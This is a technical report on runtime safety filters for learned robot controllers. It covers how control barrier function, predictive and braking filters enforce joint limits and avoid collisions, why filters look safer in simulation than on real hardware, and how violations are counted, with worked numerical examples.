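# Testing runtime safety filters for learned robot controllers on real hardware

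## What a runtime safety filter does on a robot

A runtime safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each command while the robot runs and changes any that would violate a physical constraint, such as a joint's range, its top speed, the torque (turning force) its motor may apply, or the minimum distance between the robot's own parts or between the robot and other objects. The controllers in this report are learned policies, which are programs trained to map sensor readings to robot commands. Some learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator (reinforcement learning), while others learn to copy recorded human demonstrations (imitation learning). The filter is needed because neither kind of training guarantees that the next command will stay within the robot's limits.

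### From the policy to the motor

A robot arm or leg is a chain of stiff links with a motor at each joint and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes the full path of a command on two such machines, the Kinova Gen3 (an arm with seven joints) and the Unitree H1 (a humanoid with 19). On the H1, the policy runs 40 times a second (40 Hz). Its inputs include the body's tilt, the angles and speeds of the leg joints, and the desired walking velocity. For each leg joint, it outputs an offset *a* from a fixed reference posture *q*₀, and the joint should move towards the angle *q*₀ + *a*. The policy's command, before any filter changes it, is called the nominal command.

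A target angle does not turn a motor. A proportional-derivative (PD) loop converts it into torque:

τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here *q* and *q̇* are the joint's measured angle and speed. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second resists motion like a damper. The loop runs at 400 Hz on the H1 and at 1,000 Hz on the Kinova, where the policy runs at 100 Hz. On both robots, it recomputes the torque ten times for each policy output. Because the simulator emulates this loop during training, the policy learns to control the joint with the spring and damper attached. A target beyond the joint's range may therefore be harmless if the joint stays within its range, and a fast joint can overshoot its limit even when the target is within range.

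For this reason, Muraccioli and colleagues filter the torque that the target would produce. Their filter runs at the faster rate, calculates the acceleration that torque would cause, and replaces the torque if the motion would break a constraint. The Kinova accepts the corrected torque directly. The H1's interface accepts only position targets, so the software solves the PD equation for the target that yields the corrected torque. The computation takes about 0.35 milliseconds of a 2.5-millisecond cycle.

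Other designs put the filter earlier in the control chain. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, used a Franka FR3 arm and a policy that outputs batches of 16 small joint movements, each meant to last 33 milliseconds. The arm carries out six before the policy computes a new batch. The filter determines a thousand times a second whether the arm may continue along the planned movements, and a separate controller then turns the result into torque.

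The manufacturer's firmware is the last layer in the chain and can shut the robot down regardless of what the software above it commands. Muraccioli and colleagues triggered such a shutdown on the Kinova by starting the arm from the manufacturer's default posture instead of the one used in training. The unfiltered policy drove the fourth joint beyond its limit, and the arm stopped. With the filter on, the joint stayed within its range.

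### What counts as a safety filter

A runtime safety filter has to check more than whether the robot is within its limits now. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, explains why. A fast-moving joint two degrees from its end stop is still within its limits, but the motor may be too weak to stop it in time. The filter therefore needs a control invariant set, which is a set of states within the robot's limits where every state has some allowed command that keeps the robot in the set. If the filter keeps the robot inside this set, no joint will move too fast to stop before its limit.

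*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts software as a safety filter for a given set of starting states only if a robot that starts in one of them remains safe at all later times. It calls the states in which the filter leaves the nominal command unchanged the filter-inactive set. The larger this set, the less the filter disturbs the policy. This definition is strict. It applies to a mathematical model of the robot, and much of the software called a safety filter would not satisfy it even in that model. The looser usage is more common, and it is sensible for hardware tests, which are meant to find out how well the software does its job.

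Most robots also carry simpler checks. *Hardware Safety Layers*, an undated guide to putting trained policies on robots, lists the usual ones: reject any command that is not a finite number, clamp each joint target to its permitted range, limit the change from one step to the next, and hold the last safe target if the policy stops sending commands. All are worth having, but a clamp limits a single number and does not account for where the motion is heading. When Muraccioli and colleagues made a simulated H1 walk at an aggressive speed, most runs with the unfiltered policy ended because the robot exceeded its joint limits, and capping the torque did not change this.

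Three other safeguards often go under the same heading as filters.

*Safety training* shapes the policy before deployment. One method, Constraints as Terminations, randomly ends training episodes early when the policy breaks a limit, so the policy learns to stay away from limits. Another caps the expected total violation over a run. Both make violations less likely on average in situations like those in training, but neither checks commands on the robot, and a new limit requires retraining. The H1's walking policy was trained using Constraints as Terminations with its torque limits included, yet it still exceeded them on the real robot. Safety training can be combined with a runtime filter, and Muraccioli and colleagues added theirs to this policy.

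A *monitor* estimates whether the robot is about to fail and raises an alarm. The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) learns from recordings of successful and failed runs. It scores the risk in the current camera view, then forecasts the risk that would follow from the policy's proposed action. Another part of the system handles the response to the alarm. Results in *RESCUE* (2026) support evaluating monitors together with the interventions they trigger, since a correct prediction of failure is of little use if the response does not help. A filter has the response built in, so any test of the filter also tests the response.

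A *hardware stop* is a shutdown like the one the Kinova's firmware performed. It works independently of both the policy and the filter, and it ends the motion instead of correcting it, as a filter would. An arm bolted to a table then has to be restarted, but a walking humanoid that loses torque will probably fall. Some hardware stops are certified safety functions, meaning their reliability has been assessed under a safety standard. Research filters generally haven't been assessed this way.

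### How the main kinds of filter work

The oldest rigorous method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, starts from the states that violate a constraint and works backwards to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. Schoellig and colleagues point out that the computation uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so ten grid points per variable would give a grid of a hundred trillion points. The filters used on robots in practice replace the full set with something that takes less computation.

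**Control barrier functions.** A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of the robot's state that is non-negative wherever the state is safe. The filter limits how fast this value may fall, and the limit tightens as the robot nears the boundary, so a joint can move freely in mid-range but must slow down towards the end of its range. At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, usually a quadratic program (QP) in robotics, to find the allowed command closest to the nominal one. This is fast because it uses only the present state and its immediate rate of change. The filter needs the joint angles and speeds, a model of the robot's mass distribution, an estimate of outside forces such as the push of the ground, and, for collisions, the distance between each pair of bodies it monitors. Finding a suitable function is difficult. Kim and colleagues note that a purely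 geometric rule ("keep this distance positive") does not ensure that a motor of limited strength can always satisfy it. If no command satisfies all the constraints at once, the QP is infeasible, and the system needs a fallback such as damping the joints.

**Predictive filters** look further ahead. Before passing a nominal command, the filter searches for a sequence of later commands that would keep the robot within its constraints and bring it to a state where a simple controller can hold it safely. If such a backup plan exists, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the command that makes a plan possible. The designer does not have to find a barrier function for the whole range of motion, but needs a model that stays accurate over the full horizon and a computer that can solve a harder optimisation at every step. Model predictive shielding, a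 variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre and switches to it if the check fails.

Predictive filters can interfere too much. Kim and colleagues explain that the backup variants they review judge a command by whether the backup would succeed, so the filter may step in when the policy would have been fine on its own. A related method, gatekeeper, reduces this problem by searching for the latest moment at which a switch to the backup would still work. A filter can also keep the robot safe but leave it stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car park with a wall across the policy's preferred route. A predictive filter tied to that route avoided the wall but did not reach a parking space in any of 50 runs. A version that considered four candidate routes together parked successfully in 99 of 100 runs,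 50 with the wall and 50 without. Because these runs were simulated, they test the filter's logic but not its behaviour on real hardware.

**Braking along the planned path.** The filter of Römer and colleagues brakes the arm along its planned path and never steers it off that path. It computes a smooth trajectory through the policy's planned movements. At each check, it joins a short stretch of this trajectory to a complete stop along the same path. It then calculates all the space the arm might occupy during that motion and all the space a nearby person might reach in the same time. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm proceeds. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The core of the safety proof is that every accepted step has a verified stop. The proof depends on bounds on the arm's deviation from its trajectory, the error in the measured positions of people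 and objects, the speed of those people and objects, and the delay in sensor data.

The argument for braking is that a policy learned from demonstrations is unreliable in situations the demonstrations did not cover, and a filter that pushes the arm sideways, away from a hand, can put the arm in such a situation. Römer and colleagues saw this with a CBF filter on their arm. However, a braking filter will keep the arm stopped for as long as an obstacle stays in its way, and Römer and colleagues left such obstacles to future work.

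**Learned estimates of danger.** Some hazards are hard to write as equations, and some policies work from camera images, which don't directly give the positions of objects. Filters for these cases use a neural network, often called a critic, trained to score how safe a command is. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains its critic to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation. A command passes if its score is zero or more. If the score is negative, a second network, trained to avoid collisions, takes over. The filter needs images, the robot's geometry and a lot of training experience that includes collisions, but not a verified list of obstacle positions.

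A learned filter does not come with a proof of safety. In simulation, CrossSafe lowered the share of runs with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on robots it had trained on, and to 49.8% on robots it had not. One full pass through the networks took 73 milliseconds, longer than the 40-millisecond control step. A simulation can be paused during that time, but a real arm keeps moving. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic weakness: a critic trained only on the avoiding policy's own behaviour gives inaccurate scores for the nominal policy's commands, which are the ones a filter has to judge.

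The four kinds of filter differ in what information they need about the robot's surroundings, which matters for testing. A filter that limits joint range or torque can rely largely on sensors inside the robot. A filter that prevents collisions with people is limited by how accurately their positions are measured.

### Simulation and the sim-to-real gap

Nearly all of these filters are first developed in a simulator, a program that uses approximate equations to compute how a robot would move and what its sensors would read. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many of the things that simulators leave out or simplify, including links that bend under load, friction that varies, joints that wear, and batteries whose voltage drops when the motors draw the most power. It separates the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments,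 from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's scores in the two. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy tolerates the differences between the environments. The broader term sim-to-real gap covers any difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on the real robot.

A comparison of a safety filter in simulation and on hardware should use violations, meaning measured breaches of a physical constraint, rather than task score. A filtered robot might finish its task equally often in both settings but break its torque limits in only one. The filter's own predictions come from a model that may be wrong in ways the simulator does not reveal.

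There is less hardware evidence for runtime safety filters than the number of published methods would suggest. Muraccioli and colleagues write that notable earlier filters for learned policies had been tested only in simulation, or had not been tested on constraints such as joint limits and collisions. Römer and colleagues tested for collisions on a real arm, but two filters from 2026, CrossSafe and one by Jun and Joa, have only simulation results. The question to settle is therefore what one must measure on a real robot before claiming that a filter keeps it within its limits.

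## Joint limits and collisions as conditions a filter can enforce

A filter can enforce a physical constraint only if its designer has written it as an inequality between quantities the robot measures or estimates. The inequality also determines what counts as a breach in a hardware test, and researchers do not all use the same inequality for a given constraint.

### What each constraint limits

At each end of its range, a joint has a mechanical end stop that blocks further motion and a software limit, set at a slightly tighter angle to keep the joint clear of the stop. A filter's designer can add a further margin, as *Constrained Passive Interaction Control* (2024) does by placing the filter's boundary a small angle inside the limit. Crossing that boundary is much less serious than hitting the end stop, so a test report should state which angle it uses. Joint position is the constraint that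 depends least on modelling, because an encoder in the joint measures the angle directly.

The velocity constraint caps a joint's speed in both directions. Robots commonly calculate this speed from successive encoder readings, which adds some noise and delay. *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead compares the sum of the squared speeds of all the joints in an arm with the square of a single limit. Two joints that each move at 80% of that limit would pass a joint-by-joint check but fail the combined one, since 0.64 + 0.64 is more than 1. A fixed speed limit is a simplification in either form. *PlaCo* (2025), a framework for QP-based robot control, explains that a joint can move faster under a light load than when its motor has to produce high torque.

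The torque constraint limits how hard a motor may turn its joint. A hardware test needs the torque that the joint actually experienced. Some arms measure this with a torque sensor in each joint, while other robots estimate it from the motor current. Whenever the filter's optimisation has a solution, the commanded torque is within the limit by construction, so counting breaches in the commanded torque tests little more than the software.

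Software computes the self-collision distance, the gap between two parts of the same robot, from the joint angles and a geometric model of the links. No sensor measures this distance directly, so it is only as accurate as the model. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, attached a different gripper to their Franka arm, they had to retrain the neural network that predicts self-collisions.

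Computing the distance to an outside object also requires the object's position and shape. Zhang and colleagues obtained positions from a motion-capture system, which uses cameras placed around the workspace. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used a depth camera to protect objects from an arm controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motion. The software fits an ellipsoid around the object and covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five more. It puts none on the elbow or upper arm, so the elbow could hit the object without violating any of the filter's conditions. In simulated scenes with a stationary object, the median error in the position of the centre of the object's ellipsoid was 20.8 mm.

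### From a limit to a bound on acceleration

A motor's torque changes a joint's acceleration immediately, but the joint's speed and position change only as that acceleration acts over time. The CBF condition for each limit is therefore a bound on acceleration.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the basic rule for how fast a barrier function *h* may fall. The rate of change ḣ must stay at or above −α(*h*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Usually, α(*h*) is a constant gain γ times *h*.

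For an upper velocity limit *v*_max, *h* is the remaining speed margin, *v*_max − q̇. Its rate of change is −q̈, and the rule becomes

q̈ ≤ γ (v_max − q̇)

With a gain γ of 10 per second, a joint with a limit of 2 rad/s that is moving at 1.5 rad/s may accelerate at up to 5 rad/s². At 2.1 rad/s, it must decelerate at 1 rad/s² or more. The condition therefore also brings a joint back toward its limit after noise or a modelling error has pushed it over, which Ames and colleagues consider a practical advantage. Setting γ to one divided by the length of a control step gives the loosest version, in which the joint may reach its speed limit in a single step.

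A position limit needs two stages, because the rate of change of the remaining distance is a speed, which the motor cannot set directly. With *h* = *q*_max − *q*, the basic rule with gain *p*₁ gives a speed limit that shrinks as the joint approaches its end of range:

q̇ ≤ p₁ (q_max − q)

The margin in this inequality, *s* = *p*₁(*q*_max − *q*) − q̇, can serve as a barrier function in its own right. Applying the rule to *s* with a second gain, *p*₂, means requiring ṡ ≥ −*p*₂*s*. Since ṡ = −*p*₁q̇ − q̈, rearranging gives

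q̈ ≤ −(p₁ + p₂) q̇ + p₁ p₂ (q_max − q)

The speed term requires braking, and the distance term reduces the required braking while the joint is still away from its limit. The lower limits on position and velocity give matching lower bounds on acceleration. Ames and colleagues call a function that satisfies such a condition an exponential CBF. Both gains must be positive, and the joint must start with *h* and *s* at zero or above. A run that begins near the limit at high speed can violate this starting condition before the filter issues a command.

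Suppose a joint is 0.1 rad from its limit and moving towards it at 1 rad/s, and both gains are 10 per second. The bound on its acceleration is −20 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 = −10 rad/s², so the joint must brake at 10 rad/s² or more. The shrinking speed limit here is 10 × 0.1 = 1 rad/s, so the joint is at the edge of the permitted states. If it then brakes exactly as hard as the bound requires, its speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance and it approaches the limit without crossing it.

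Muraccioli and colleagues use α₁ and α₂ for two different pairs of gains in consecutive equations, but their final form replaces both pairs with a rate λ and a damping ratio ζ. Setting ζ = 1 gives *p*₁ = *p*₂ = λ/2, so λ = 20 in the example above.

For collisions, the distance *e* between the closest points of two bodies takes the place of the remaining joint range. With a safety margin *d*_s, the barrier function is *h* = *e* − *d*_s, and the same two stages give

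ë ≥ −(p₁ + p₂) ė − p₁ p₂ (e − d_s)

Here ė is negative while the bodies approach each other. Two bodies 5 cm apart, with a 2 cm margin and a closing speed of 0.2 m/s, must decelerate their approach by at least 4 − 3 = 1 m/s² when both gains are 10. If the true gap is only 3 cm, the required deceleration is 3 m/s², and the bodies are already closing faster than the first stage allows. A camera could plausibly produce this 2 cm error. To use the condition, the filter must express ë in terms of the joint accelerations, using the geometric model.

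The distance also has to change smoothly; otherwise its rate of change is undefined at some moments. When a forearm rotates past a box, the closest point can jump from one edge to another. Muraccioli and colleagues assume that such jumps do not happen. Zhang and colleagues replace the exact minimum distance with a smooth approximation. *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* uses a generalised slope that remains defined at a kink.

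If the outside object moves, its motion also contributes to ė. Zhang and colleagues include the object's displacement in their condition. Agarwal's filter has no term for the object's velocity and instead updates the object's position every five control steps. It also adjusts the gripper's velocity instead of joint accelerations, so one stage is enough. However, the protection depends on how closely the arm's own controller follows the requested velocity.

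### Combining the constraints in one optimisation

The conditions above limit acceleration, whereas a motor limit applies to torque. The robot's equation of motion connects the two:

τ = M q̈ + C q̇ + g − τ_ext

The matrix *M* describes how the robot's mass resists acceleration at each joint, *C*q̇ gives the forces that arise from motion, *g* is the torque needed to hold the robot up against gravity, and τ_ext is the torque from outside forces. The H1 has no force sensors, so Muraccioli and colleagues estimate τ_ext from its joint encoders and the motion sensor in its body. Once the current angles and speeds are known, every constraint becomes a linear inequality in the unknown accelerations. A robot with 19 joints has 114 inequalities for the upper and lower limits on position, velocity and torque, plus one for each pair of bodies the filter monitors.

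The QP then picks the allowed accelerations closest to the policy's command, and Muraccioli and colleagues compare two ways to measure closeness. Their Torque Task minimises the change from the nominal torque τ_nom, ‖τ − τ_nom‖². Their Forward Dynamics Task minimises the resulting change in acceleration, ‖*M*⁻¹(τ − τ_nom)‖². Neither task changes a nominal command that already satisfies every constraint.

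Minimising the change in acceleration and minimising the change in torque give different results when a constraint requires a correction that several joints could share. Suppose two joints have inertias of 2 and 1 kg·m², and avoiding a collision requires their accelerations to fall by a combined 10 rad/s². For simplicity, assume neither joint's motion affects the other. Minimising the change in acceleration reduces each joint's acceleration by 5 rad/s², which changes their torques by 10 and 5 N·m. Minimising the change in torque reduces the heavy joint's acceleration by 2 rad/s² and the light joint's by 8, which changes their torques by 4 and 8 N·m. Both corrections satisfy the collision condition, but the robot moves differently, and the effect on the policy's task may differ too.

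On the real H1, the Torque Task changed the policy's torque by 2.6 N·m on average and the Forward Dynamics Task by 12.4 N·m, measured across all the joints together. On its own measure, the change in acceleration, the Forward Dynamics Task had a 14% advantage in simulation but less than 1% on hardware. Muraccioli and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage on hardware to model error, which enters the Forward Dynamics objective directly through *M*⁻¹.

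### When no command satisfies every condition

The example joint had to brake at 10 rad/s² or more. Suppose its inertia is 2 kg·m², its motor can produce 20 N·m, and gravity pulls it towards the limit with 4 N·m. The motor can then brake it at no more than (20 − 4)/2 = 8 rad/s², so the QP is infeasible. Yet constant braking at 8 rad/s² would stop the joint after 1²/(2 × 8) = 0.0625 rad, well before the limit. In a posture where gravity pulls the other way, the same motor could brake at 12 rad/s² and the QP would have a solution.

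Infeasibility is therefore different from an unavoidable violation. Zanolli and Del Prete (2023), in *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, derive the highest speed from which a joint can still stop in time. Without disturbances it is

q̇ = √(2 a_max (q_max − q))

where *a*_max is the strongest available braking. For the example joint this is 1.26 rad/s. The QP already has no solution above 0.9 rad/s, so between those two speeds the filter finds no allowed command although a safe one exists.

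The position condition can also be feasible when the joint can no longer stop in time. At 0.5 rad from the limit and 2.85 rad/s, the condition with the same gains requires braking of only 7 rad/s², which the motor can deliver. But stopping from that speed takes 0.508 rad even at the motor's maximum of 8 rad/s², so the joint will cross its limit whatever the filter does. A log with no infeasible steps up to a given moment therefore does not show that the robot was safe then. With this motor, the states that these gains permit do not form the control invariant set that a filter needs.

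Zanolli and Del Prete conclude that CBFs do not resolve conflicts between constraints. Ames and colleagues' definition rules out such conflicts, because *h* is a CBF only if, in every state under consideration, some permitted command satisfies the condition. But the criticism does apply to common practice, where engineers use the distance to a limit as *h* and tune the gains by hand. According to *High Order Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the conflict with motor limits is hard to resolve in systems with many variables.

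For a single joint, lower gains are enough to prevent the conflict. In any state that the first stage permits, the position condition requires braking at no more than *p*₁ times the current speed. If the joint's top speed is 2 rad/s and it can always brake at 8 rad/s², a *p*₁ of 4 per second or less prevents the conflict. Lower gains also slow the robot. With *p*₁ at 4 per second, a joint 0.1 rad from its limit may move toward it at only 0.4 rad/s, about a third of the speed from which it could still stop in time.

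A less restrictive remedy is to build the stopping distance into the barrier function. Ames and colleagues show how to do this by simulating an evasive manoeuvre from the current state and setting *h* to the smallest safety margin along the way. For a joint that brakes at full strength, this gives *h* = (*q*_max − *q*) − q̇²/(2*a*_max), which is 0.0375 rad in the example. With a gain of 10, the basic rule now requires braking at 5 rad/s², and never more than 8 rad/s², even at the edge of the safe set.

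Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to self-collision. They simulated braking from 3 million combinations of joint angles and speeds, labelled each by whether the arm stopped without hitting itself, and trained a network to recognise the safe ones. It classified 99.27% of the test cases correctly, so its boundary between safe and unsafe states is approximate. All such methods depend on the assumed braking strength. If a disturbance can cancel up to a third of that braking strength, the highest safe speed in the example falls from 1.26 to 1.03 rad/s under Zanolli and Del Prete's formula.

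With many joints and several nearby bodies, the filter's conditions can still conflict, so it needs a fallback. Muraccioli and colleagues encountered infeasibility only when they simulated the H1 on uneven ground, at a rate of about 5% with the Torque Task and 11% with the Forward Dynamics Task. They tried two fallbacks, damping the joints and temporarily returning to the policy's own torque, capped at the motor limits. Neither kept the robot walking significantly longer than the other. Pure damping does not support a limb's weight, so a joint that gravity pulls towards its limit can keep drifting until the QP has a solution again. When its program is infeasible, Agarwal's filter executes the nominal command and records that it did so, but it provides no protection at those steps. Zhang and colleagues instead allow the outside-obstacle condition to be violated at a penalty. Zanolli and Del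 Prete command full braking once a joint is moving too fast to stop before its limit, which at least reduces how far the joint passes it.

Two systems with the same barrier functions and gains can produce different violations because they respond differently when the QP fails. A hardware log should therefore record every infeasible step and the command that followed.

### Counting violations

A violation begins when a measured value passes a stated threshold, which may be the limit itself or some distance beyond it to allow for sensor noise. Muraccioli and colleagues stopped a simulated walking trial when a joint went 1° past its position limit or exceeded its speed limit by 5%, or when two body parts came within 1 mm of each other. The violation's depth is the furthest the value goes past the limit, and its duration is the time until the value returns. Counting violations also requires a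 rule for when one ends and the next begins.

The following made-up trace shows a joint's angle relative to its upper limit, logged every 10 milliseconds. Positive values are beyond the limit.

| Time (ms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (°) | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

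The joint made the same motion in every row below.

| Counting rule | Violations |
|---|---|
| Every logged step beyond the limit | 8 |
| Every unbroken stretch beyond the limit | 3 |
| Every logged step more than 1° beyond the limit | 2 |
| Stretches beyond the limit, merged if less than 20 ms apart | 1 |
| Every step more than 1° beyond the limit, logging only every 20 ms from time 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because both peaks fall between the logged samples. Zanolli and Del Prete raise the same problem for control, where a joint can be within its limit at two consecutive steps but exceed it in between. At several hundred readings a second, this hardly matters for position, but torque can spike much faster when a walking robot's foot hits the ground.

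The counting rule can also reverse which policy has more violations. Suppose an unfiltered policy holds a joint past its limit for one stretch of 100 milliseconds, while the filtered policy keeps the joint close to the limit and noise pushes it past five times, for 10 milliseconds each time. The filter reduces violations from ten to five if we count 10-millisecond steps, but raises them from one to five if we count separate stretches. This can easily happen because a filter that lets a joint use its full range will often leave it close to the limit.

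Muraccioli and colleagues report violations per second across all joints but do not say how they count them. They measured roughly ten per second for the unfiltered walking policy. At 400 control steps a second, that could mean ten separate breaches every second or a single joint that spends 2.5% of its time beyond a limit. Agarwal avoids this ambiguity for collisions by flagging each simulated run at most once, however long the disturbance lasts. That works for a glass that falls over, but it would hide whether a joint crossed its limit briefly or stayed beyond it. For joint limits, the total time in breach and the furthest the joint goes past its limit are more informative than a count, and neither depends on how the analyst divides a long breach into events.

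## Why a filter can look safer in simulation than on the robot

With their filter on, Muraccioli and colleagues counted no violations on the simulated H1 but some on the real one, although both ran the same policy with the same velocity command. A CBF filter's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which explains the difference.

The filter guarantees that a robot starting in a safe state stays safe, but only if the filter's model predicts the robot's motion correctly, the measured angles and speeds are accurate and current, the motors produce the requested torque, and the QP has a solution at every step. A typical simulated test meets most of these conditions automatically. The simulator and the filter often load the same file of masses and link lengths. The simulator also gives the filter exact joint angles without delay and applies the requested torque in full.

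Zero violations in such a test are evidence that the programmers coded the constraints correctly and chose workable gains. This is useful because a reversed sign in one constraint could drive a real joint into its end stop. But the test cannot show whether the conditions hold on the robot, because nothing in it could make them fail. Feasibility is a partial exception, since a simulator can reveal conflicts between constraints if the test reaches the states where they occur.

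Muraccioli and colleagues attribute their results to error in the filter's predictions. They used the same model of the H1 to train the policy and to run the filter, so this error was close to zero in simulation, but it was larger on the real robot.

### How each condition can fail

An error in the modelled mass changes how hard a joint brakes. The joint in the earlier example has an inertia of 2 kg·m² and a gravity load of 4 N·m that pulls it towards its limit. To brake it at 5 rad/s², the filter commands 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 N·m. If the arm is holding a tool that the model leaves out, and the tool raises the inertia to 2.4 kg·m² and the gravity load to 5 N·m, the same torque brakes the joint at (14 − 5)/2.4 = 3.75 rad/s², a quarter less than intended. The manufacturer's model of the robot can also be wrong, and the one for the H1 was off by more than 8 kg.

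Friction opposes motion, so when a filter's model leaves it out, the robot usually has more braking than the model predicts. Friction becomes a problem when the filter relies on it. The H1's filter uses a disturbance observer, which compares the robot's momentum with the model's prediction and attributes the difference to a single unknown torque at each joint. The estimate of this torque includes friction. When a joint reverses direction, its friction changes sign, but the estimate takes time to follow and is briefly wrong by up to twice the friction torque.

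A motor may also deliver less torque than the filter commands. If the example motor produces 10% less than 14 N·m, the joint brakes at (12.6 − 4)/2 = 4.3 rad/s². The braking falls by 14% rather than 10% because the gravity load stays the same.

Sensor noise affects speed estimates more than position estimates. If two encoder readings taken 2.5 milliseconds apart are each wrong by 0.0001 rad, in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 0.08 rad/s. With both position gains at 10 per second, this shifts the permitted acceleration by 1.6 rad/s². Averaging over more readings reduces the noise but makes the speed estimate less current. Camera measurements of outside objects usually have much larger errors.

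A walking robot also has to estimate how its body is moving, since no joint encoder measures that. Muraccioli and colleagues assume that the foot on the ground does not slip, and use it as a fixed reference. The software estimates how much weight each leg carries from the estimated external torque at the knee. If a foot slips, the estimated body speed is wrong, and so is the estimate of external forces that depends on it.

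Even an exact measurement is out of date by the time the robot acts on it, because the joint keeps moving while the robot reads its sensors, solves the QP and sends the command. Many simulators pause simulated time during these steps, so they leave out this error.

The robot keeps applying its last command until a new one arrives. The loosest form of the velocity condition lets a joint accelerate enough to use all its remaining speed margin in one step. If the computer misses a deadline, the robot applies that acceleration for two steps, and a joint that started 0.1 rad/s below its limit ends 0.1 rad/s above it. If the condition has a gain of 10 per second and each step lasts 2.5 milliseconds, a missed deadline does little harm, because two steps use only 5% of the margin.

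On the H1, the held command is a target angle, which gives the right torque only at the measured joint angle and speed. If the motor's control loop updates faster than the filter, the torque changes as the joint moves away from the measured angle. With a spring gain of 200 N·m/rad, a joint moving at 1 rad/s changes the spring term by 0.5 N·m in 2.5 milliseconds. If the joint is already braking at its torque limit, this could push the torque slightly past that limit. Running the filter faster would reduce the effect, but rates above 400 Hz caused delays in the robot's interface.

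Contact causes the most abrupt errors. When a foot lands, the force from the ground rises within milliseconds, but the disturbance observer registers it late because it smooths its estimate to suppress noise. Muraccioli and colleagues think this lag probably contributed to the violations that remained on the real H1, all of which were of joint speed. This is plausible because an unpredicted acceleration of 100 rad/s² lasting 5 milliseconds adds 0.5 rad/s to a joint's speed but moves the joint only about 0.001 rad. A simulator also computes foot impacts, but their sharpness depends on the stiffness its designer chose for the foot and the ground.

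Feasibility also depends on the model. The QP may return a solution that needs 20 N·m of braking torque when the real motor can supply only 17. The log then records a feasible step, but the joint does not slow down as planned.

### How far past the limit the robot can go

Muraccioli and colleagues derive a bound on the effect of these errors. Let *d* be the largest difference, in rad/s², between the acceleration the filter plans for a joint and the acceleration the joint actually has. For a velocity limit with gain γ, the remaining speed margin *h* then satisfies

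h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt) − (d/γ)(1 − e^(−γt))

The contribution of the starting margin *h*(0) fades over time and the last term approaches *d*/γ, so the joint's speed can exceed its limit by up to *d*/γ. At that overshoot, the filter requires a deceleration of γ × *d*/γ = *d*, which is just enough to cancel the error. Under this weaker guarantee, called input-to-state safety, the robot stays close to the safe set but not necessarily inside it.

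For position limits and collision distances, the overshoot scales with *d*/(*p*₁*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two gains in the position condition. This is because, when a joint is at rest that far past its limit, the filter requires an acceleration of *d* back towards the permitted range.

Suppose *d* is 2 rad/s², which for the example joint corresponds to 4 N·m of torque missing from the model. With a velocity gain of 20 per second, the joint can exceed its speed limit by 2/20 = 0.1 rad/s. With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 10 per second, it can exceed its position limit by 2/100 = 0.02 rad. A delay of 20 milliseconds at 1 rad/s removes another 0.02 rad of margin, because the joint has moved that much closer to its limit since its position was measured. Together, the two position errors total 0.04 rad, or about 2.3°. Either alone could exceed the 1° threshold at which Muraccioli and colleagues ended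 their simulated walking trials. Both errors are zero in a simulator that shares the filter's model and has no delay.

How far the delay makes the joint overshoot depends on how the filter brakes. If the filter lets the joint run at 1 rad/s until the last moment and then brakes at full strength, the joint overshoots by the whole 0.02 rad. If the filter slows the joint gradually, there will be less overshoot, or none, because the joint is already moving slowly when it nears the limit.

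Higher gains reduce the bound but require harder braking. In the table below, *d* is 2 rad/s², the two position gains are equal, and the velocity gain is their sum. The last column shows the braking that the position condition requires when a joint moving at 1 rad/s reaches the edge of the permitted states.

| Each position gain (per second) | Speed overshoot (rad/s) | Position overshoot (rad) | Braking required (rad/s²) |
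|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 20 |

The example motor can brake the joint against gravity at no more than 8 rad/s². Only the lowest of the three gain settings keeps the QP feasible at this speed, and it allows the largest overshoot. This disadvantage of low gains would not appear in a simulator without model error, where the overshoot is zero at every setting.

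The bound is useful only if *d* is known, and Muraccioli and colleagues give no measured value for either robot. *d* is also likely to vary. An error in mass causes a larger acceleration error when the filter brakes harder, and a foot impact can cause a larger error than any measured while the foot is in the air. The bound also stops holding when the QP becomes infeasible, which model error makes more likely. With both position gains at 10 per second, a joint that approaches its limit 0.1 rad/s too fast needs an extra 2 rad/s² of braking, which the motor may not be able to supply.

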